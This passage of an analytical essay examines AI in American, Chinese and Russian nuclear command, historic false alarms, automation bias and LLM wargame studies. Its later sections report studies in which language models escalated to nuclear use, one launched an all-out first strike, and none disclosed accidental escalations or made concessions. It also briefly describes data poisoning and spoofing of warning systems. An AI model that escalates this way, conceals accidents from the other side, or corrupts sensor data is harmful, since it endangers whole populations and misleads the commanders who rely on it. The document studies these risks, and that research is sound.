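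The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Agahi reports that in 2026 it announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss. This would go further than sorting radar tracks, because the software would help determine which facts are related. It is still a plan, and armed forces often announce software that they never put into service.

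Old equipment has slowed the adoption of AI. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system for sending nuclear orders until 2019. Modernisation gives engineers a chance to add AI. Saalman sees potential for it in several systems described in material published by the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, including radio receivers, terminals for bomber crews and the voice conferencing that connects the president with his commanders. In a conferencing system, AI could be used simply to predict when a part will fail.

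The evidence is much firmer for maintenance and stockpile work. Drones inspect the surface of B-52 bombers, and in 2023 the Air Force announced plans to fit the bombers with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. Saalman infers from the similar demands on the two aircraft that the B-2 bomber probably uses similar tools. She found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident missiles that American submarines carry.

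The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, uses AI to model how they behave, search for new materials and check for defects. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would get access to its models, and that it would install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Part of the work concerns nuclear security. An error in this work could leave a warhead less reliable than its designers believe, but it could not cause a false alarm, and engineers would have months or years to find it.

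The best overall judgement comes from Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cyber defence of NC3. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp cannot see every secret programme, but their view fits Cotton's testimony.

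The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review, the document that sets out an administration's nuclear policy, in 2025, and it appears not to have published one by late 2026. A new review might have made the official position clearer. The administration has not explicitly overturned the 2022 review, which committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop.

### China

Chinese officials disclose far less. A government white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response among the capabilities that China wants for its nuclear force, but gives few details about how they work. Much of what outsiders know about the chain of command comes from foreign analysts. A 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, concluded that a nuclear order would probably go straight from the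 Central Military Commission to the launch units. It also described a growing network of radars and warning satellites. Saalman reasons that AI would help officers sift the data from such a network. She is probably right that it would be useful, but that doesn't show that China has installed it.

In the summary of her survey, Saalman says that China "has integrated" a range of AI-enabled functions in its missiles, bombers and radars, but in the chapters she mostly discusses what AI could or may do. For example, she argues that pattern recognition would help the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, hit moving ships, which gives China a good reason to want the technology. She says that the H-6N bomber and the planned H-20, which China has not yet shown in public, "may have some level of AI inclusion". She found no Chinese discussion of AI for the missiles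 on China's submarines.

If the DF-26 did get such guidance, an analyst counting AI in China's nuclear forces could reasonably include the missile or leave it out. Engineers might develop the software entirely for conventional attacks on aircraft carriers, but the missile can also carry a nuclear warhead.

Other evidence comes from specific projects. A state-owned missile company began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars. Researchers at the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight and so are harder to track than ordinary warheads. In 2022 China equipped a commercial satellite, Jilin-1, with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. In the technical sense, precision is the share of detections that are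 correct, so software with 95 per cent precision could still miss most of the missile launchers in a picture.

Many of the Chinese military contracts in the survey date from 2020. They include orders for image analysis, satellite software and a system to detect cyber threats, and several came from the Strategic Support Force, a branch that China dissolved in 2024. AI has changed a lot in the six years since 2020, so China may well have much more of it by now than these contracts suggest, or some of the projects may have failed.

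Chinese military researchers have also connected an experimental AI to the commercial chatbots Ernie Bot and Spark to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. China's armed forces use the language model DeepSeek for non-combat support. No public evidence links these systems to nuclear command. The academy that develops China's nuclear warheads has published AI research on materials and on simulating clouds of debris. This research resembles some of the work at the American laboratories, and it is plausible that the academy uses it to design warheads.

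Chinese researchers write a good deal about what American AI might do to China's deterrent. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 such studies, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*. One of them, which two Chinese military institutes published in 2026, also warned China against adopting AI hastily, because algorithms might amplify false data in a crisis and lead commanders to make disastrous decisions. So at least some people in the Chinese armed forces know about the danger, but it is unclear whether they influence what the Rocket Force buys.

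### Russia

The clearest official Russian example is Poseidon, a very large torpedo with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. Putin presented it in March 2018 and announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested one under reactor power. Gebara, a US Air Force general, called it an "autonomous underwater vehicle" in testimony to Congress (Gebara 2026). "Autonomous" most likely means it finds its own way to a target people have chosen, much as a cruise missile does. There is no public sign that it can decide to start a war.

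Its autonomy could still matter a great deal after launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, a speed chosen only for illustration, the weapon would take nearly three days to travel 7,000 kilometres. Throughout that time, its software would have to navigate and avoid obstacles without help. Radio signals travel badly through seawater, so Moscow might have difficulty recalling the weapon if the two governments agreed to stop fighting before it arrived. Nobody outside Russia seems to know how much of the software was trained on data and how much follows fixed instructions.

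The National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which opened in 2014, includes the command post for Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Russian officials have boasted of its supercomputer and, in later years, of AI that helps to analyse information there, but outsiders cannot check these claims. The centre also runs conventional operations and monitors routine matters such as military construction, so it could use AI daily without AI having any part in nuclear decisions.

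Russia has rebuilt its early-warning system with new Voronezh radars and, since 2015, new satellites. Modern radars have to distinguish missiles from satellites, debris and atmospheric effects, and machine learning is one obvious way to do this. Russian engineers may well use some, but older statistical methods can work too. Western export controls have made advanced chips harder for Russia to buy, which would hinder the training of large language models much more than it would hinder radar software.

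The Soviet Union designed Perimeter in the 1970s and 1980s, long before today's AI, to pass on a launch order if an attack destroyed the leadership. In most accounts, human officers make the final decision. Western writers still often cite the system as proof that Russia has already automated nuclear war. The evidence on Russia as a whole is too thin to support confident claims either way.

### How ordinary software reaches nuclear commanders

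Much of the AI that could influence a nuclear decision lies outside the nuclear systems themselves. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams points to intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Armed forces already use AI for these tasks in conventional wars, and the results help shape what leaders believe about an enemy's intentions before any warning satellite detects a launch.

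In the spring of 2026, the US military sent aircraft with armed troops to intercept a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters, acting on false intelligence that it was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model, which apparently combined secret intercepts with material from the internet and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. Officials looking for further confirmation discovered the error a few minutes before the operation was due to begin. The Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai recounts this from a CNN report, in which one person involved said the episode could have started a war with China.

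The model was not part of any nuclear system. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, said the analyst appeared to have used a chatbot not designed for targeting, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Such tools are now widespread. The Pentagon's own AI platform serves about three million people. A rule that covered only NC3 would not have applied to this analyst, even though the analyst's report concerned nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed state.

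People checked the intelligence and stopped the operation, so one could also take the incident as evidence that human control works. But they had time to look for confirmation, while the officers in a missile attack conference would have only minutes.

The rule about independent sensors does give them a safeguard that the boarding party lacked, because a chatbot's report cannot take the place of a radar track. It can, however, change how officers interpret one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows by how much:

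odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × strength of the evidence.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the alarm is during a real attack than without one. Suppose this number is 1,000. An officer who thought the chance of an attack that night was one in 10,000 should raise his estimate to about 9 per cent after the alarm. If a mistaken intelligence summary had already persuaded him that the chance was one in 100, the same alarm should raise his estimate to about 91 per cent, even though the satellites and radars worked equally well in both cases.

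These numbers are invented, and real leaders don't calculate like this. They also draw on diplomats, spies and their own knowledge of the other leader, which would usually reduce the effect of a single bad report. That protection weakens if several sources rely on the same AI-written summary, because they will seem to confirm one another when they are repeating the same mistake.

Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, thinks this influence is already pervasive. According to Al Bayan's report of his remarks to The New York Times, he said all the information and analysis that bear on whether to launch now pass through AI systems. "All" is surely too strong, since much of the American warning system still depends on older software and human operators, and Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon's priorities also supports a more limited claim. But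 Reiner is probably right about the trend, because the Pentagon is putting most of its AI effort into intelligence and planning, which also inform nuclear decisions.

### Authority to launch

There is no public evidence that the United States, China or Russia has given an AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Reiner says no state has. The evidence is strongest for the United States, where the law and published procedures leave the decision to the president and Strategic Command's leaders have repeatedly rejected the idea. China joined the United States in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though its white paper a year later referred more vaguely to "relevant weapons systems". For Russia, the evidence is mainly that its doctrine reserves the decision for the president and that Perimeter, by most accounts, still needs people. Secret arrangements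 could exist in any of the three, but a leader would have little reason to want one while his officers could still receive and carry out his orders.

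## Would AI make a false alarm more or less likely to start a war?

Early warning of attack is the part of nuclear command most likely to use AI already, and leaders would have only minutes to notice a mistake. Long before AI, American, Soviet and Russian officers several times saw an attack on their screens when none was under way. Their responses are the best evidence of how people behave when a warning system shows a nuclear attack.

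### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the centre in Colorado that assesses missile warnings, and at other command posts. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a working computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead attributes the false alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that neither the radars nor the satellites showed any missiles. Leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned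 Scientists. Some people had doubted the warning from the start, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time.

The alarms of June 1980 offer more evidence of how crews handle contradictory information. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, so engineers could tell that the lines were working. A 47-cent chip began putting the digit 2 into this message at random.

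At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD then reported that no sensor had detected anything, but false numbers kept appearing: 2,020 missiles on one screen, 200 on another, and then 220 that had supposedly landed.

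By about 2.40 every command post believed the data were wrong, according to a Senate report that Podvig cites. But at 2.49 the duty officer at the Pentagon called senior commanders into a threat assessment conference, the last step before a conference that includes the president, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to reproduce the fault. It returned three days after the first alert, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their bombers.

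On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported five American missile launches to a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds over a missile base in Montana. The designers had angled the satellite's view past the edge of the earth to keep such light out, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors.

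Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he also mentioned that the ground radars showed nothing. How close this came to war is uncertain. The satellite warnings may also have gone automatically to the General Staff, and Podvig thinks it unlikely that Petrov prevented a strike on his own.

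On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising from the coast of Norway, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Russia went on high alert, according to the National Security Archive, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Specialists still disagree about how seriously the Russian command took the alarm.

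Officers could catch these errors without advanced technology. In 1979, radars and satellites that showed no attack were enough to expose the error. They should have been enough in 1980 too, but officers who had the radar and satellite data still gave weight to a screen full of random numbers.

### The Soviet computer that measured the danger

At the time of Petrov's alarm, Soviet leaders were also getting monthly reports from a computer program that was supposed to show when an American attack might become likely. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had developed it in the 1970s and called it VRYAN, an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), written by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board and kept secret for 25 years, describes how the program worked.

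VRYAN expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power and played no part in detecting missiles. It combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength, based on what Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 percent and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as critical, and by 1984 the figure was 45. One partly censored passage of the report suggests that the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the figure falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that anyone had tied VRYAN to military plans, and it couldn't tell how far the program influenced the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership.

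The weak point was the KGB's starting assumption that the United States might attack once it was strong enough. More data on steel production or missile numbers could not have corrected that assumption. The board also suspected that a scientific-looking model especially appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to watch for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack, a campaign that CIA (1997) calls RYAN. The CIA study concludes that Soviet fears were probably genuine. But Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent home alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. A modern AI that estimates an enemy's intentions would have to learn from intelligence reports too, and some of those would also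 contain warnings their writers didn't believe.

### What better software could do

Optimists about AI in early warning think it could catch errors like those of 1979 and 1980 faster than people can. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), and the experts often mentioned more reliable warning as a benefit. Software could combine data from many more sensors than a crew can follow, reduce the number of false warnings and give leaders more chance to calm a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz report a similar argument in *Out of the Loop* (2025), that earlier and more accurate detection would give leaders more time to think. Shanahan, who is generally worried about AI in nuclear command, also counts better early warning among its possible benefits.

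Combining sensors works because gravity largely determines a missile's path once its engines stop. Software can use a satellite's sighting of a launch to predict where and when a radar should detect the warheads, and it can check hundreds of such predictions at once. If the radar detects nothing where 200 warheads should be, the software can immediately lower its estimate of the danger. Such software would probably have rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 in seconds, because no satellite sighting or radar track matched the numbers on the screens.

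AI would have helped Petrov less. The satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes of warning, but Soviet radars could detect American warheads only about 15 minutes before they landed. Even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes, so Petrov could infer little from their silence at first. Pattern-recognition software might have identified the reflections that caused the false alarm, but only if engineers had already collected examples of them. Russia has been recording such events since then, and Forden and colleagues already considered its collection enviable in 2000.

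In 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile because Norway's letter announcing the launch hadn't reached them. An AI could have matched the rocket to the letter if someone had entered the letter into the system, but a clerk could also have phoned the operators to tell them about the launch.

Engineers also fixed most of these faults without AI. The Americans stopped running training tapes on the main warning computer and changed the format of NORAD's message. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not spoil both views at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), based on a workshop with 30 specialists, recommends comparing any proposed AI with simpler fixes like these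 before installing it.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

Warning software trained on simulated attacks learns the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulations. If every simulated attack has hundreds of missiles, the software may learn to dismiss a warning of five, as Petrov did in 1983. He was right, but the software could be wrong if an enemy really fired a few missiles to force an end to a war. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed urged great care in creating and testing simulated data.

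Even good software may fail when conditions differ from those it was trained on, which engineers call distribution shift. A crisis among nuclear powers would bring many unusual conditions at once. Both sides might be jamming radars and moving satellites, with hundreds of conventional missiles in the air. Engineers could train the software on simulated crises, but they would have to guess what sensors would detect in a real one.

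Shaw and colleagues propose that the system report an attack only when several different models agree. This protects well against an error that only one model makes, but much less well against errors the models share because they learned from the same simulations or depend on the same damaged satellite.

An enemy could also attack the data. In a poisoning attack, someone alters the examples that software learns from so that it later makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In spoofing, someone feeds false signals to a sensor or network during operation. The Federation of American Scientists points out that changes too small for people to notice can sometimes make image-recognition software misidentify an object. The senators who investigated the 1980 alarms saw how confused the crews had been and already worried that an adversary might deliberately put stray data into the warning system to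 cause more confusion.

A government would rarely want to convince its enemy that missiles were coming, since the enemy might fire back. It might have more reason to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that crews stopped believing their screens. A third party, such as a terrorist group or another state at war with one of the two countries, might want a false alarm to be believed. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher cited by Shaw and colleagues, expects AI to make false data easier to insert than to detect. If he's right, more data will not always improve warning. Independent sensors would still help, because an attacker would have to deceive several of them consistently and at the right moments.

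### What an alarm is worth

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real depends on how often the system gives false alarms and how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in every 100,000 ten-minute periods, or about one every two years. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack in any such period is one in ten million. Over ten million periods, there would be one attack on average, which the system would almost certainly catch, and 100 false alarms. So only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

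In symbols, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm and *f* is the rate of false alarms,

chance that the alarm is real = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

All the figures in the table are invented. In the last two rows, an alarm counts only if two systems of the same quality both report an attack.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Rate of false alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
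|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 99% |
| Crisis that also disturbs the sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| Calm, two fully independent systems | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | about 99.9% |
| Calm, two systems that share one false alarm in 100 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 10 million | about 50% |

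The imagined system is better than the American one was in 1980. According to Podvig, NORAD told Senate investigators that faulty equipment produced false information two or three times a year. Each year, 1,500 to 2,000 real physical events also led officers to hold the lowest level of conference call, although they considered fewer than 100 of these a possible threat to North America.

In calm times an officer should nearly always assume that an alarm from a single system is false, and the officers of 1979 had good reason for their doubts. The same alarm is far more credible during a crisis, but how much more depends on the rate of false alarms in a crisis. Nobody knows that rate, because there have been too few confrontations between nuclear powers to measure it as engineers can measure the peacetime rate, over many years. An officer who relied on the peacetime rate would think an attack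 99 per cent certain when the true figure might be 50 per cent. A leader who feared losing his missiles on the ground might fire them on either estimate.

The last two rows show that a joint alarm is nearly certain to be real if the two systems are independent, but that the chance falls to about even if one false alarm in 100 also appears on the second system. One AI that processes the data from both the satellites and the radars could create such a link, even though the sensors remain separate.

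A confidence score can be misleading too. Suppose engineers train the software on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it then reports an attack with 99 per cent confidence. Unless the engineers have corrected for it, this figure is based on attacks being as common as harmless events. If the real chance of an attack was one in ten million before the report, it is still only about one in 100,000 afterwards. An officer who sees only "99 per cent" on the screen cannot know this.

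AI is therefore likely to help most in peacetime, when a false alarm is already unlikely to start a war. It could also reduce false alarms in a crisis if engineers kept the sensors separate and tested the software under bad conditions. But officers would come to trust it after years of good performance, and they might then trust it too much in a crisis, when it was least reliable.

### An officer in Petrov's place

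Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that officers would correct such a mistake. Psychologists have studied it most closely in aviation. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The cockpit computer falsely warned of an engine fire, although the other instruments showed no sign of one. All the pilots who received this warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who felt personally accountable checked the instruments more often and made fewer mistakes.

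Nuclear crews work in pairs, but this may not stop them from following wrong computer advice. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that pairs followed such advice as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced these errors but did not help people notice problems the computer had missed.

Two later experiments involved military decisions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked more than 500 people, mostly students, to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave an answer, which was in fact random. When it differed from the participants' own, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

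Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an officer more likely to trust it too much.

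These studies tested airline pilots and civilians. Few experiments have used serving military officers, and there seems to be no public experiment on a missile-warning crew. The stakes were also much lower. A pilot who shuts down one healthy engine can usually still land, so obeying a warning that might be false is a sensible precaution if checking takes time. Officers who might help start a nuclear war would presumably check more carefully.

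The 1980 alarms give some support to both views. Officers at Strategic Air Command twice sent crews to their bombers because of warnings on a screen that other evidence contradicted. The second time, NORAD already knew that its system was producing errors. But the officers took only steps they could reverse, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. Automation bias may be much stronger for precautions than for irreversible acts. Precautions can still be dangerous in a crisis, because an enemy who detects bombers starting their engines may take precautions too.

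People can also make mistakes by disbelieving a machine that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members expecting an attack reported that it was descending. Better software, or more trust in the software they had, might have saved the passengers. Officers therefore need to know when AI is likely to fail, not simply be told to distrust it.

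Petrov could see that the system was reporting five missiles and compare this with his idea of how a war would begin. An officer with an AI might see only "attack, 97 per cent", and would then have nothing to compare. The wording and colour of an alert also matter. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one announcing preparations for launch, though both might describe the same event.

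Podvig thinks that a human in the loop guarantees little if that person only follows a checklist. In 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could telephone NORAD to ask whether the attack was real. If AI had generated the assessment, such a call might not help, because NORAD's staff might not know how the software had reached its conclusion either. He suggests that letting the crews answer on the checklist that they did not trust the system might have helped. An officer in Petrov's place would need that option, the separate readings from each sensor, and commanders who would not punish reasonable doubt. Petrov believed that the investigators of the 1983 alarm tried to make him a scapegoat.

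### What would happen to the minutes saved?

Suppose incoming missiles take 25 minutes to arrive, officers need eight minutes to detect and assess the attack, and sending the order and launching take another five. The president then has 12 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time for detection and assessment, he has 16. These figures are illustrative, but the optimists are right that under the present American procedure, any minute saved earlier would go to the president by default.

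The president might not keep the extra time. If the enemy then deployed missiles that arrived four minutes sooner, he would be back to 12 minutes. The AI would also be hard to give up, because without it he would have only eight. Commanders might instead use up the extra time by adding more checks or preparing more complicated plans.

The Soviet Union had a similar experience without AI. In the late 1970s its radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American intercontinental missiles. New radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Late that year NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and by Soviet calculations the warning time for an attack on Moscow fell to about eight minutes. (The American figures for the missile's range put Moscow out of reach, but Soviet planners believed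 that it could fly farther.)

The Soviet armed forces were also learning to fire faster. In early 1980 submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of receiving an order. By the middle of the decade they could launch within 20 minutes. This gave leaders more ways to retaliate quickly, but a mistaken order could also take effect sooner.

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that AI would have the same effect, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions and speeds up the whole conflict. There is no direct evidence on this yet. The outcome will depend largely on how governments plan to use the time AI saves. A government could require that any minutes saved be spent checking the warning, and could practise this in exercises. Its rivals would struggle to confirm this, and might speed up their own forces anyway. A government can also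 gain time without AI, most simply by giving up launch on warning, provided enough of its weapons and leaders could survive an attack.

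## Would an AI choose nuclear weapons?

Musk's argument depends on an AI judging a first strike to be the best path to victory. Nobody can test this on a real launch system, so researchers give LLMs imaginary crises and count how often they choose nuclear weapons. The two main studies, both from 2026, got very different results. In one, 95 per cent of the games reached what the author classes as tactical nuclear use. In the other, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers told the models and how they counted the results.

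### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which LLMs ran eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. Most of the models escalated, and some started arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted it. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the training OpenAI uses to make its chatbots helpful and cautious.

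In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave LLMs and national-security experts the same wargame, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many points but could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it covers only the earlier stages of a crisis. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

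### Twenty-one games between rivals

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer LLMs against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power that loosely resembled the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

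In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a planned action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received descriptions of these actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

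Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the computer had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. A nuclear-level action could be as mild as announcing that a side was considering nuclear weapons. Only the side that had the accident was told that the change was accidental.

A side won by gaining enough territory, or by being ahead when time ran out. Territory generally went to whichever side had chosen the more violent action, and the gain was larger when the difference in violence was larger. If only one side launched an all-out nuclear attack, it could win the game immediately, before the other side had a turn to retaliate. The models could see how territory had shifted after every turn, so they had a chance to learn that escalation gained territory.

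The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of its 14 appearances. (A game against its own copy counts as two.)

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | "Tactical use" or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

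All-out war happened three times, twice by accident. In one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and the accident rule raised that choice by one step. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule raised that choice by three steps to an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war, though a few of the paper's footnotes wrongly say that GPT-5.2 did.

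Gemini's choice comes closest to what Musk described. Payne had told both sides that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours, and that "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Gemini launched on the fourth turn. Under the condition for a first strike, *q* > *A* / *B*, a person who believed the briefing might also have attacked, because it made an enemy attack look very likely and the losses from striking first look small. In the same scenario, Claude pointed out that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and had significant gaps. It first pulled its forces back to their starting positions, and it later won the game. Whether a model attacks after a briefing like this may therefore depend on how much it doubts the briefing.

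### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports widely repeated Payne's statement that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. This is 20 games out of 21, which agrees with his other figures. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne counted every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher steps are threats. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three cases that seem to fit this description, so a nuclear weapon probably went off in between 17 and 20 games. His totals also include accidental escalation.

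Even 17 games out of 21 is a lot, but the models chose nuclear weapons much less often than the headline might suggest. Games lasted almost 16 turns on average, and each side made a choice every turn, so there were many chances to use nuclear weapons at least once. Payne lists 28 choices at the tactical nuclear level or above, not counting those made in a game's last turn. If every last-turn choice was also at that level, the total would be at most 70, or about 11 per cent of the roughly 650 choices the models made.

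### Deadlines, accidents and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, Payne told the models about a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but it won six of eight with a deadline. In a typical open-ended game, it went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it reached the tactical level or higher every time.

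In one of these games, the two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous but that otherwise it was certain to lose, so it fired one and won. A leader who is losing a conventional war faces a similar gamble. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

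The deadline games also had more frightening stories. In one, the models read that defeat would destroy their regime and that they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. On average, Claude and Gemini acted about as aggressively in games with deadlines as in games without them, so the more frightening stories did not make every model more aggressive.

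Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the other side when an escalation was unintended, but none did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Kennedy, by contrast, delayed retaliating after the United States lost a U-2 over Cuba. Leaders who relied on such models for advice might be less likely to stop an accident from growing into a war.

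Payne found the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne does not count this as a concession, but Khrushchev did something similar when he took his missiles out of Cuba, and much of the world saw that as backing down. Several scenarios also discouraged compromise with warnings that allies would defect or rivals would press harder if the model looked weak.

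Threats didn't work well either. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent stepped back on the next turn only 27 per cent of the time. This could be because LLMs generally tend not to retreat or because the scoring gave them little reason to, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

### Advice on one decision at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of making them fight each other. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries involved and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

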